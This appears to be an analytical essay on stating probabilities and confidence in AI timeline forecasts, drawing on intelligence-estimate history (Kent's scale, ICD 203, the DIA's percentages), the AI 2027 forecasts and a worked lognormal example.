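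That was not a worst case, because the Soviets knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known. Steury adds that the Soviets also had spies, captured German scientists and access to published American reports. The CIA's analysts did not believe that the spying had helped. Burr estimates that the spying saved a year or two, and allowing for even six months would have put the "absolute lower limit" before the date of the actual test.

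The late date was based on an expected shortage of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had bought up supplies elsewhere. In December 1946, however, a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

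The analysts did notice this. They wrote in June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets lacked the ore for a project of that size. They could have inferred instead that their ore estimate was too low. It was, because the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. By July 1948 the CIA had raised its estimates of the reserves and of the number of bombs the Soviets would have by 1955, but it still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first one.

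By July 1949 the evidence was better, but some of it was misleading. Arneson wrote that the committee had definite proof of a large program to make heavy water, which one type of reactor needs. If the Soviets relied on that type alone, they could not have enough fuel before mid-1951. The mid-1950 date allowed for signs that they had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. There were no rumors of the graphite that another type of reactor needs, but Arneson wrote that such a reactor could not be dismissed. In October the CIA worked back from the explosion to conclude that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

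The committee had several scenarios, and to give the probability of a bomb by a set date, it would have had to judge how likely each one was. Suppose its members had given a 25% chance that a graphite reactor was already making plutonium and, if it was, a 20% chance of a bomb by the end of 1949. That route alone would have given a 5% chance (0.25 × 0.2) of a bomb by then. This would have been a low figure for something that happened eight weeks later, but a planner would have seen that a bomb in 1949 was possible.

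### *AI 2027* and its title

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrated the arrival of superhuman AI period by period. They called the scenario their best guess and one of many possible futures, but many readers took the single year in the title to mean more than the authors intended. On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

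The AI Futures Project reports the medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. At release, the year in the title was the group's mode but no longer Kokotajlo's median.

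The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, and the press reported it as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The project objected that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it was confident about 2027, which it had never been. Several outlets, including the Washington Post, had also compared the mode of the old forecast with new figures that were not modes. Some had credited Kokotajlo with dates that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

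Comparing an old mode with a new median makes a change of view look bigger than it is. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the project assumes, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. A reader who mistook the mode, 2027, for the old median would calculate shifts of three and a half years for Kokotajlo and seven and a half for Lifland.

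Readers could also confuse these dates with the one on the model's website, which was the arrival date that results when every input is set to its median value. The project warns that this date can differ significantly from the median of the forecast.

The reporters made mistakes, but the authors' presentation had made them easy to make. The authors concede that the comparison was "tricky" because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. A scenario has to set its events in some year, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. But far more people see a title than a note, and nothing in this title indicated that, by the authors' own medians, the event would probably come later.

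### A worked example

Summaries of the same forecast can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Let *T* be the number of years from the end of 2026 until the event, and suppose that *T* is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a waiting time because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of late dates.

The median, *m*, and the spread, σ (sigma), determine the curve. Here *m* is 3 years and σ is 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 16 months and 6 years 8 months. In the formulas below, *e* is the constant 2.718.

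| Summary | Formula | Years after the end of 2026 | Date | Chance that the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date, set at 5% | *m* × e^(−1.645σ) | 0.80 | October 2027 | 5% |
| Mode | *m* × e^(−σ²) | 1.58 | Mid-2028 | 21% |
| Median | *m* | 3.00 | End of 2029 | 50% |
| Mean | *m* × e^(σ²/2) | 4.13 | Early 2031 | 66% |

The probability that the event happens within *t* years is

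P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / σ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the end of 2028, *t* is 2. The logarithm of 2/3 is −0.405, dividing by 0.8 gives −0.507, and 31% of the bell curve lies below that value. The same steps give the other deadlines.

| Deadline | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 8% |
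| End of 2028 | 31% |
| End of 2029 | 50% |
| End of 2031 | 74% |
| End of 2036 | 93% |

The most likely date is in mid-2028, but the event will probably not have happened by the end of that year. A headline that read "AI forecast for 2028" would mislead almost everyone, even though it would report the mode accurately. The forecast gives 2028 a 22% chance and 2029 a 19% chance, so a small piece of news could also change the most likely year without changing much else.

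The mean has a different weakness, which is that a small chance of a very long delay can move it by years. Suppose the forecaster adds a 5% chance that the event will take a hundred years and leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged. The mean moves from early 2031 to late 2035, while the median moves by about two months. Few readers would want the headline date to shift that far because of a 5% chance.

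The median is steadier, but it leaves out the spread. If the median stays at the end of 2029 and only σ changes, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 0.3% with σ at 0.4 and 18% with σ at 1.2. Two forecasters with these views would give the same median, but the first would consider an emergency plan for 2027 a waste of money, while the second might think one should already be in place.

A median also moves later as time passes without the event. If 2027 ends without it and nothing else has changed, the median in the example moves from the end of 2029 to April 2030. A reporter could call that a delay, although the forecaster has learned only that the event did not happen in 2027.

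### A short table of deadlines

The deadline table above avoids most of these problems, and an estimate should use one like it as its main statement of timing. Four to six rows are enough. The dates should come from decisions readers face, so an office whose safeguards take three years to build needs a row three years out. At least one row should be early enough to have a low probability, because the 1949 estimate gave no probability for such early dates. Later editions should keep the same deadlines so that readers can compare them row by row.

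Analysts can then give the probabilities they believe, and planners can decide how much risk to accept. In the example, an official who will accept a 10% chance of being too late has to be ready by late January 2028, while one who will accept 50% has until the end of 2029. Neither has to guess, as Arneson's readers did, whether someone has already added a margin of safety.

Busy readers are likely to remember one number from the table, whatever the analysts intend. The analysts should therefore choose two figures and state them in one sentence above the table, such as "a 31% chance by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029". Giving two figures makes it harder to mistake the forecast for a date. The sentence should always say "by the end of", since a careless reader may take 50% for the chance in 2029 alone, which is 19%. If the estimate gives an earliest plausible date, it should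 also give the percentage used to define it. In the example, that date is June 2027 at 1% and late January 2028 at 10%.

### The chance that the event never happens

The lognormal curve assumes that the event will happen eventually. A forecaster who doubts this can multiply every figure by *q*, the chance that it ever happens:

P(event by *t*) = *q* × Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / σ)

With *q* at 90%, the chance by the end of 2028 falls from 31% to 28%, by the end of 2029 from 50% to 45%, and by the end of 2036 from 93% to 84%. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, moves to May 2030. The deadline table works for any value of *q*, but there is no longer a mean date, because a date can't be averaged with "never". If *q* were below 50%, there would be no median either, and a forecaster who still gave one would be describing only the cases in which the event happens.

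A row with a distant deadline can convey almost the same information as a row labeled "never", which would be honest but which no judge could ever rule on. In the example, a row for the end of 2100 would show 90%, leaving a 10% chance that the event does not happen this century. The analysts should add a sentence on what makes up that 10%, because a technical barrier, a lasting ban and a catastrophe that ends AI research require different preparations. If the forecast already assumes that there will be no ban, the analysts should list that assumption with the forecast's conditions and leave a ban out of the 10%.

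Anyone who combines several people's answers has to treat "never" as later than every date. If nine forecasters answer 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050, never and never, the middle answer is 2035. Dropping the two "never" answers would move the middle answer to 2032, three years earlier.

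## Choosing words or numbers for the likelihood

In March 1951, the Board of National Estimates issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, then a member of the board, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

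Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the board members' failure to understand one another shook him more than their failure to inform their readers. About twenty experts had worked on the draft, which was the board's twenty-ninth estimate in some five months. Nobody knew how many of the other estimates contained the same kind of agreement.

A panel on AI could hide just as wide a disagreement by calling transformative AI by 2030 a serious possibility.

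### Kent's scale and the opposition to it

Kent worked out a remedy with Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board. They first listed eleven phrases with odds for each, but soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

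Kent left "possible" off the scale. He reserved it for events that were neither certain nor impossible but for which the evidence supported no odds, and he banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". He also disliked phrases that expressed likelihood twice, such as "we believe it likely". "We believe" was one of his synonyms for "probable", so a literal reader would multiply 75% by 75% and get 56%.

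Some of Kent's colleagues welcomed the scale and pinned it to their walls. Others laughed at it or never bothered to learn what it was. Kent called his most serious opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought writing about human affairs could give only a general sense of the odds, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because the evidence often would not support "probably". Kent considered that fudging, but he admitted that many readers were poets too and might miss a mathematician's meaning however carefully he wrote.

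Kent gave up on printing the scale in every NIE. The armed services were more receptive. General Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent, later printed the scale inside the cover of the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimates, according to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of the agencies' attempts to express uncertainty.

In a footnote, Kent raised a problem he did not solve. A 30% chance that something important is true is a highly significant finding, but on the scale it becomes "improbable" or "unlikely", which sounds much more dismissive than the analyst intends. Kent advised using a few more words.

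The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the opposite problem with the same number three years earlier, in 1961, when President Kennedy asked them to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the Chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30%, but told the President in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable. In 1977, Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

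Describing a 30% chance as "a fair chance" makes it sound too high, and describing it as "unlikely" makes it sound too low. In the running example from the previous section, the event has a 31% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

### The American and British scales

Both countries now have official scales with seven bands. ODNI offers two sets of terms for the American bands and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets in one product.

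| American terms (ICD 203) | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25% to about 35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
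| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55% to about 75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands share endpoints, so an analyst who gives an event a 20% chance can call it either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The scale also covers only 1% to 99%, so it has no term for a forecast that gives transformative AI a 0.3% chance by the end of 2027, as in one variant of the running example.

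The British scale covers those extremes but has gaps between its bands. Defence Intelligence, which developed the first version in the early 2000s, says in *communicating probability* (2023) that the gaps are meant to avoid "a false impression of accuracy". They also spare analysts an argument over whether 37% is "unlikely" or a "realistic possibility". Unlike the similar phrase that embarrassed Kent, "realistic possibility" has a definition.

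The five figures from the running example translate as follows.

| Deadline | Chance | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 8% | Very unlikely | None: between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" |
| End of 2028 | 31% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| End of 2029 | 50% | Roughly even chance | None: between "realistic possibility" and "likely" |
| End of 2031 | 74% | Likely | Likely or probable |
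| End of 2036 | 93% | Very likely | None: between "highly likely" and "almost certain" |

Three of the five figures fall in gaps in the British scale. Most of the scale's limits are approximate, so an analyst could round 8% up to 10% and write "highly unlikely", or round 93% up to 95% and write "almost certain". The 50% figure is harder to place, because a "realistic possibility" has to be below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. The scale has no term for an even chance, so a British analyst cannot state the median of a timeline forecast in the official vocabulary.

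The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defends using words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That reason is weaker for AI timelines, which forecasters usually produce as numbers, because an office that turns those numbers into words discards information. The numbers still depend on human judgment, since someone chose the median and the spread.

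### How readers interpret the words

The official scales work only if readers use them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, reports that one person may read "likely" as a chance of at least 50% and another as at least 75%. Each person usually reads the word in much the same way from one text to the next, although some studies contradict this.

David Budescu and colleagues tested whether a published scale helps readers understand probability words. They asked people what "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" meant in sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines these words. One group had no guidance, another could consult the IPCC's table at any time, and a third saw the range beside each word, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group's answers came closest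 to the IPCC's definitions. Consulting a table, which is roughly what intelligence services expect of their readers, was less effective. The result held in later samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages.

That account of the climate studies comes from Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. They add that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found the same advantage for the American scale. Wintle's team gave 924 people online the ICD 203 terms in one of four formats, such as "X is very unlikely (05–20%)", and compared their interpretations with the official ranges. The two matched better when the range was printed in brackets than when the word appeared alone.

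None of these studies tested numbers without words, so Mandel and Irwin did. They analyzed answers from 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. Participants first saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. They then read a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, half of whom might survive or die. Some saw the likelihood described as "likely" or "unlikely", some saw the word with its range, and some saw only the range. All estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

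Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given only the word made an estimate inside NATO's range, compared with 69% of those given the range, with or without the word. In the words-only group, the typical estimate was close to 50% whether the forecast was "likely" or "unlikely", and more than a third answered between 49% and 51%. Rereading the scale just before answering helped these participants, but they still did worse than those given the range.

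Nearly a third of the people given numbers also missed a range that was still on their screens, so some of the errors must come from inattention. Paid online volunteers may well read less carefully than officials, but the people who misunderstood each other in 1951 were professionals. The study also gives no reason to think that adding a word to a number makes it clearer.

The wording of the event may matter too. Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel found that people interpreting a forensic assessment distinguished "probable" from "improbable" better when the terms described a defendant's being fit to stand trial than when they described the defendant's being unfit. Mandel and Irwin looked for a similar effect by describing civilians as surviving or dying, and found none.

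The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research on words for low probabilities, in which people most often associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never happen. For example, they took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. Another experiment compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, alone or followed by the number, people leaned toward outcomes at the far end of the range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one.

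The order of the words and the number matters for early AI dates. An official who reads that transformative AI is "very unlikely (8%)" to arrive by the end of 2027 may assume it will not happen. "An 8% chance (very unlikely)" gives the same information and is less likely to have that effect.

### How much accuracy the bands lose

Words could still be good enough if forecasters cannot tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament funded by the American intelligence community's research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people answered 380 questions on topics including elections, Chinese growth and North Korean nuclear tests.

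The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. On the American scale, a forecast of 31% becomes 32.5% and a forecast of 8% becomes 12.5%. If the forecasters' finer distinctions had been noise, this rounding would not have worsened the scores. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

| Bands used for rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
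|---|---|---|
| Seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like high, medium and low | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

For the whole group, using the official American scale did reduce accuracy, but only slightly. The average Brier score was 0.153, so a 0.7% rise would be about 0.001. The best forecasters lost more because their numbers contained more information. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability.

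The losses were greatest at the ends of the scale. When the researchers used seven equal bands, rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse for forecasts below about 14%, but only 2% worse for forecasts near 50%. The 86% is so large partly because good forecasts in that range have scores close to zero, so even a small change is a large percentage. Still, it suggests that a difference of a few percentage points matters more at 8% than at 48%.

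These forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead. Friedman and colleagues found similar losses across the horizons in their data, but none of their forecasts ran for several years, and nobody has shown that someone forecasting AI can distinguish a 31% chance by 2028 from a 35% chance. The tournament results therefore support using numbers but give little reason to care about the last digit of a figure in the middle of the scale.

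Misunderstanding of probability words is a stronger reason to prefer numbers than the precision lost by rounding. Replacing 31% with the midpoint of "unlikely" changes the estimate by 1.5 percentage points, whereas readers' interpretations of the same word can differ by dozens of points.

### The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried numbers in its daily work. In the early 1970s, officials at the White House and the Pentagon complained that intelligence reports gave conclusions without showing how uncertain they were. The most persistent critics were Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth and his aide Anthony Cordesman. General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA director in May 1976, told Marchio that he and Graham had felt the same frustration. They thought that if "the weatherman could use numbers", analysts could too.

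The trial began in January 1976. In selected notices, appraisals and estimates, analysts gave the probability of a judgment as a percentage and added a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The DIA then surveyed 750 readers of its notices and received 128 replies. A majority liked the percentages, particularly for making briefings more credible, but few cared for the letters. Readers considered the percentages most useful in current reporting and somewhat less useful in estimates, which weakens the case for using them in long-range forecasts. Because only 17% replied, people who already had strong views may be overrepresented.

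In July 1976, the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgments in its notices. It did this until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years or so. In 1978, the Office of Management and Budget reported that customers in the Secretary of Defense's office had singled out the percentages for praise.

Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why the practice ended, but he thinks the loss of its sponsors was among the main reasons. The committee through which Ellsworth and others had pressed for numbers ended in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. Wilson's successor, General Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that quantifying uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". Demand outside the Pentagon was also weak. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence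 found little concern about words such as "probably", although interviewees admitted that not everyone understood them the same way.

There were also practical difficulties. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the notices, blamed insufficient training and the failure to track how accurate the judgments were. That failure undermines the comparison with weather forecasting, because meteorologists learn the next day whether it rained, while the DIA's analysts seldom found out how well calibrated their percentages were. An office that forecasts AI could repeat the mistake, because its main question may take years to resolve.

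At least four NIEs between 1992 and 1994, on subjects including Croatia, Iraq and Russia, still gave key judgments as percentages or betting odds. But the DIA eventually rejected its own experiment with numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a January 2015 memorandum in which the agency told analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood.

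### The case against numbers

The most common objection to numbers is that they look more scientific than the judgments behind them. A 2007 NIE on Iraq explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asks how a six-in-ten chance differs from a seven-in-ten chance, other than in the analyst's greater conviction.

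If numbers create an illusion of rigor, they might make leaders too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in 2015 on 407 national security officials, mostly American officers around the rank of colonel, and on a larger group of online volunteers. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, and many also read about a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Some saw the chances in words such as "likely", and others saw percentages such as 65%. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

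Percentages did not make people more willing to act. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, average support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online volunteers also became more cautious with numbers. In the main sample of 208 officials, however, support for acting fell by only 0.10 overall, which could easily be chance.

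The researchers could not tell whether numbers made people weigh the risks more carefully or made them distrust the plan. Some readers probably took "likely" to mean more than 65%, which may be a simpler explanation. The caution does not apply directly to AI. Waiting was the safe option in the hostage story, but it may be more dangerous than acting for an official deciding whether to start work on safeguards that take three years to build.

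A second experiment was less favorable to numbers. The same 208 officials, and another large online group, answered 35 questions about world affairs. Thirty had answers the researchers could look up, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some participants answered with percentages and others with seven verbal terms. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words.

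Overconfidence accounted for the difference. Officials who answered in numbers gave estimates that were 26 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 19 for those who used words. The size of the accuracy gap depends on how one converts words into numbers for scoring, but it was at least 6% under the other methods the researchers tried. They found no significant difference among participants who were better than average at the task, and they suspect that professional analysts would have less of this problem.

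This is a real drawback of asking people for numbers, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* likewise notes that people's intuitive percentages tend to be overconfident. But the problem arises when analysts make forecasts, not when others read them, and training reduces it. An hour's instruction improved the accuracy of participants in the Good Judgment Project. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. An office can train a few analysts more easily than it can teach a scale to everyone who might read their work.

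Analysts also have their own reasons for being reluctant to use numbers. Several studies that Mandel and Irwin cite found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Words are easier to produce. They are also harder to check, which may be comfortable for the analyst but doesn't help the reader. An analyst who wrote "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, unlike one who wrote "80%".

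Giving a range addresses the worry about false precision better than using vague words. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of data from Wintle's team, Mandel and Irwin suggest leaving out the words and using the range to show the analyst's own uncertainty. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. No single American term would cover that forecast, because it runs from "unlikely" through "roughly even chance" to "likely".

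### Proposals for other scales

Some critics think the official scales are too fine. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former American analyst, proposes four bands instead of seven, with "unlikely" below 30% and "possible" from 30% to 50%. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, because analysts just use "likely" and "unlikely". The analyst also sat through debates over "likely" or "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer.

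The point about what analysts actually do matters, because a scale they ignore is useless. The complaint that ICD 203 makes them draw distinctions as fine as five percentage points is less fair, because only the two bands at the ends are that narrow. The bands for "unlikely" and "likely" are each 25 points wide. Four bands would probably also lose more accuracy than seven, though Friedman and colleagues did not test four. For AI timelines, the proposal would put a 3% chance and a 28% chance of early arrival under the same word, and few planners would treat them alike.

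By contrast, a proposal from the AI safety community urges researchers to adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in texts for the public. Egg Syntax, a user of the forum LessWrong, published it in August 2024 as *AIS terminology proposal*. Egg Syntax argues that climate scientists have refined these terms over three decades of political controversy, and that AI researchers face similar confusion.

The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap on purpose. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "extremely likely" 95–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%. The lower terms mirror these, from "unlikely" (0–33%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), with "about as likely as not" (33–66%) in the middle. "Likely" sets only a minimum, which suits a scientist who wants to say the chance is at least two in three. It works less well in a table of forecasts by deadline, because 74% by the end of 2031 and 93% by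 the end of 2036 are both "likely", and 8% and 31% are both "unlikely".

Egg Syntax concedes that plain numbers are usually better, and suggests that writers who use the IPCC's terms add the figure in parentheses. Egg Syntax also acknowledges the objection that AI researchers sometimes discuss risks too small or too large for those terms.

Adding another scale also increases the confusion between scales. An 85% chance is "very likely" in Washington, "highly likely" in London, and only "likely" at NATO and under the IPCC's scheme, where a weaker term would also fit. When the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, readers could have taken this to mean 55–80%, 60–90% or 66–100%, depending on which scale they were used to.

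### A rule for AI timelines

An estimate of AI timelines should give every likelihood as a number with a deadline, followed by the official word in parentheses if the office requires one. American analysts must use the terms in ICD 203, but the directive does not forbid putting a number beside them. These analysts should name the scale once. In the running example, the opening judgment could read as follows.

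*There is a 31% chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2028 (unlikely) and a 50% chance by the end of 2029 (roughly even chance). There is an 8% chance, or about one in twelve, that it will have happened by the end of 2027 (very unlikely). The terms are those of ICD 203.*

Analysts should not say only that transformative AI "could", "may" or "might" arrive by some date, because almost anything could happen. If they cannot put odds on an event, they can follow Kent and call it "possible", without a modifier, but they should explain why they cannot give a figure.

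Figures between about 10% and 90% need only be given to the nearest five points. The deadline table can keep its 31% and 74% so that readers can check them against the formula, but the last digit is not worth defending. Below 10% and above 90%, whole percentages are worth keeping. Rounding 8% to 5% or 10% changes the chance of early arrival by a quarter or more, and rounding it to zero could lead to a program being cancelled. For chances below 1%, "less than 1%" is usually precise enough.

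A small probability of early arrival should never be expressed as a word alone. The number should come first, ideally with a sentence on what is at stake, since an 8% chance may justify one precaution but not another. The conditions should also appear beside the probability. Kent's office once printed a warning in red across some speculative tables on nuclear weapons, in case someone separated them from the text. A line under the deadline table reading "assumes no halt to frontier training" would serve the same purpose.

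Numbers matter most when a forecast changes, because the official words can stay the same after a large revision. Suppose new evidence moves the median in the running example nine months earlier, from the end of 2029 to the end of March 2029, but leaves the spread unchanged.

| Deadline | Old chance | New chance | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 8% | 16% | Very unlikely (unchanged) |
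| End of 2028 | 31% | 44% | Unlikely (unchanged) |
| End of 2029 | 50% | 64% | Changes from "roughly even chance" to "likely" |
| End of 2031 | 74% | 84% | Changes from "likely" to "very likely" |
| End of 2036 | 93% | 97% | Changes from "very likely" to "almost certain" |

The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 has nearly doubled, and an official who will accept a 10% risk of being too late now has to be ready by October 2027 instead of January 2028. Yet the terms for the first two deadlines have not changed. If the median then moved one more month, the figure for 2028 would rise from 44% to 46% and the term would change from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance". A reader who followed only the words would miss the big revision and notice the small one. The directive's rule on explaining changes should therefore apply to the numbers, even when the word stays the same.

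## Stating confidence separately from likelihood

Two analysts can give the same probability based on very different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of a candidate with a 50% chance of winning an election. One analyst may have reached that figure through a rigorous study that found the race even, while another may have chosen it because they had not studied the race at all. A confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, helps readers tell the two cases apart.

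Confidence refers to the strength of the analysis behind a judgment and is separate from the likelihood of the event. ODNI's ICD 203 lets analysts base their confidence on the logic and evidence for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on how well they understand the topic.

### Keeping the two apart

A sentence that breaks ICD 203's rule against combining a confidence level with a likelihood might read as follows.

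*We have low confidence that the event is unlikely to happen by the end of 2028.*

Some readers will think that the event is unlikely but the evidence is poor. Others will think the analysts doubt that it is unlikely, and will start preparing for it. The corrected version uses the figure from the running example, gives likelihood and confidence separately, and adds what could change the judgment.

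*There is a 31% chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2028 (unlikely). We have low confidence in this judgment, because most of the evidence on how fast AI research is accelerating comes from the companies that do it. Internal data from a second company could move the figure by ten points in either direction.*

The analysts should already have allowed for the poor evidence when they chose the 31% figure, so a reader who lowers it because confidence is low counts the same doubt twice.

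### The British ratings

British analysts attach an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low to their key judgments. The UK Government defines analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" under an assessment of likelihood. Analysts choose the rating using a tool with three categories. "Information Base" covers the sources, "Analytical Rigour" covers how the analysts examined them, and "Complexity & Volatility" covers the topic, including how quickly the situation is changing.

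An analyst applying these headings to an AI timeline would ask whether outsiders have checked the capability figures, whether the forecast holds up under a different forecasting model or starting date, and how often the field has surprised people lately. Most long-range AI forecasts would score poorly on volatility however good the work behind them, so most would probably be rated "low" confidence.

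The written statement that accompanies each rating is therefore more useful than the rating. Analysts use it to explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence.

### Why the American levels confuse people

The American system has a more basic problem. According to a critical paper on confidence levels from the National Intelligence University, a federal college for intelligence staff, ICD 203 had required analysts to state confidence levels since 2007 without defining them (ODNI, 2024). ODNI released the paper in 2024 in response to a freedom-of-information request, but it uses information only up to April 2019. The current text of the directive still has no definition.

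Most agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. "Moderate" appeared to be the default for most products. A reader who sees "moderate confidence" on estimates from two agencies therefore can't assume that it means the same thing in both, or that the analysts considered the rating carefully.

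The rule about separate sentences was meant to reduce the confusion. After senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council and the writers of the President's daily briefing in 2013 to state probability and confidence separately. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015. According to the university's account, the disagreements continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. One analyst suggested that the agencies were trying to use one scale for ideas "that require at least two scales".

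The paper that ODNI released sets out four options:

- **Reinforce** the levels by giving all agencies the same definitions and criteria, after a trial that the agencies would be free to judge a failure.
- **Refine** them by rebuilding the concept, for example because the levels cannot show important changes in certainty.
- **Replace** them with another way of measuring and conveying uncertainty.
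- **Do nothing.**

The paper asks readers to choose among these options without recommending one, but it casts doubt on the first option's premise that the underlying concept is sound. That doubt seems right, because common definitions would help only if analysts knew what single thing they were rating.

### Three separate questions

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts' confidence ratings have combined at least three things. They divide confidence into three parts, building on what they call second-order uncertainty. This is the weight an analyst gives to each probability that might be the right one to state given the current evidence. An analyst who says 30% might think 25% and 35% are nearly as defensible, or might think the same of 10% and 60%.

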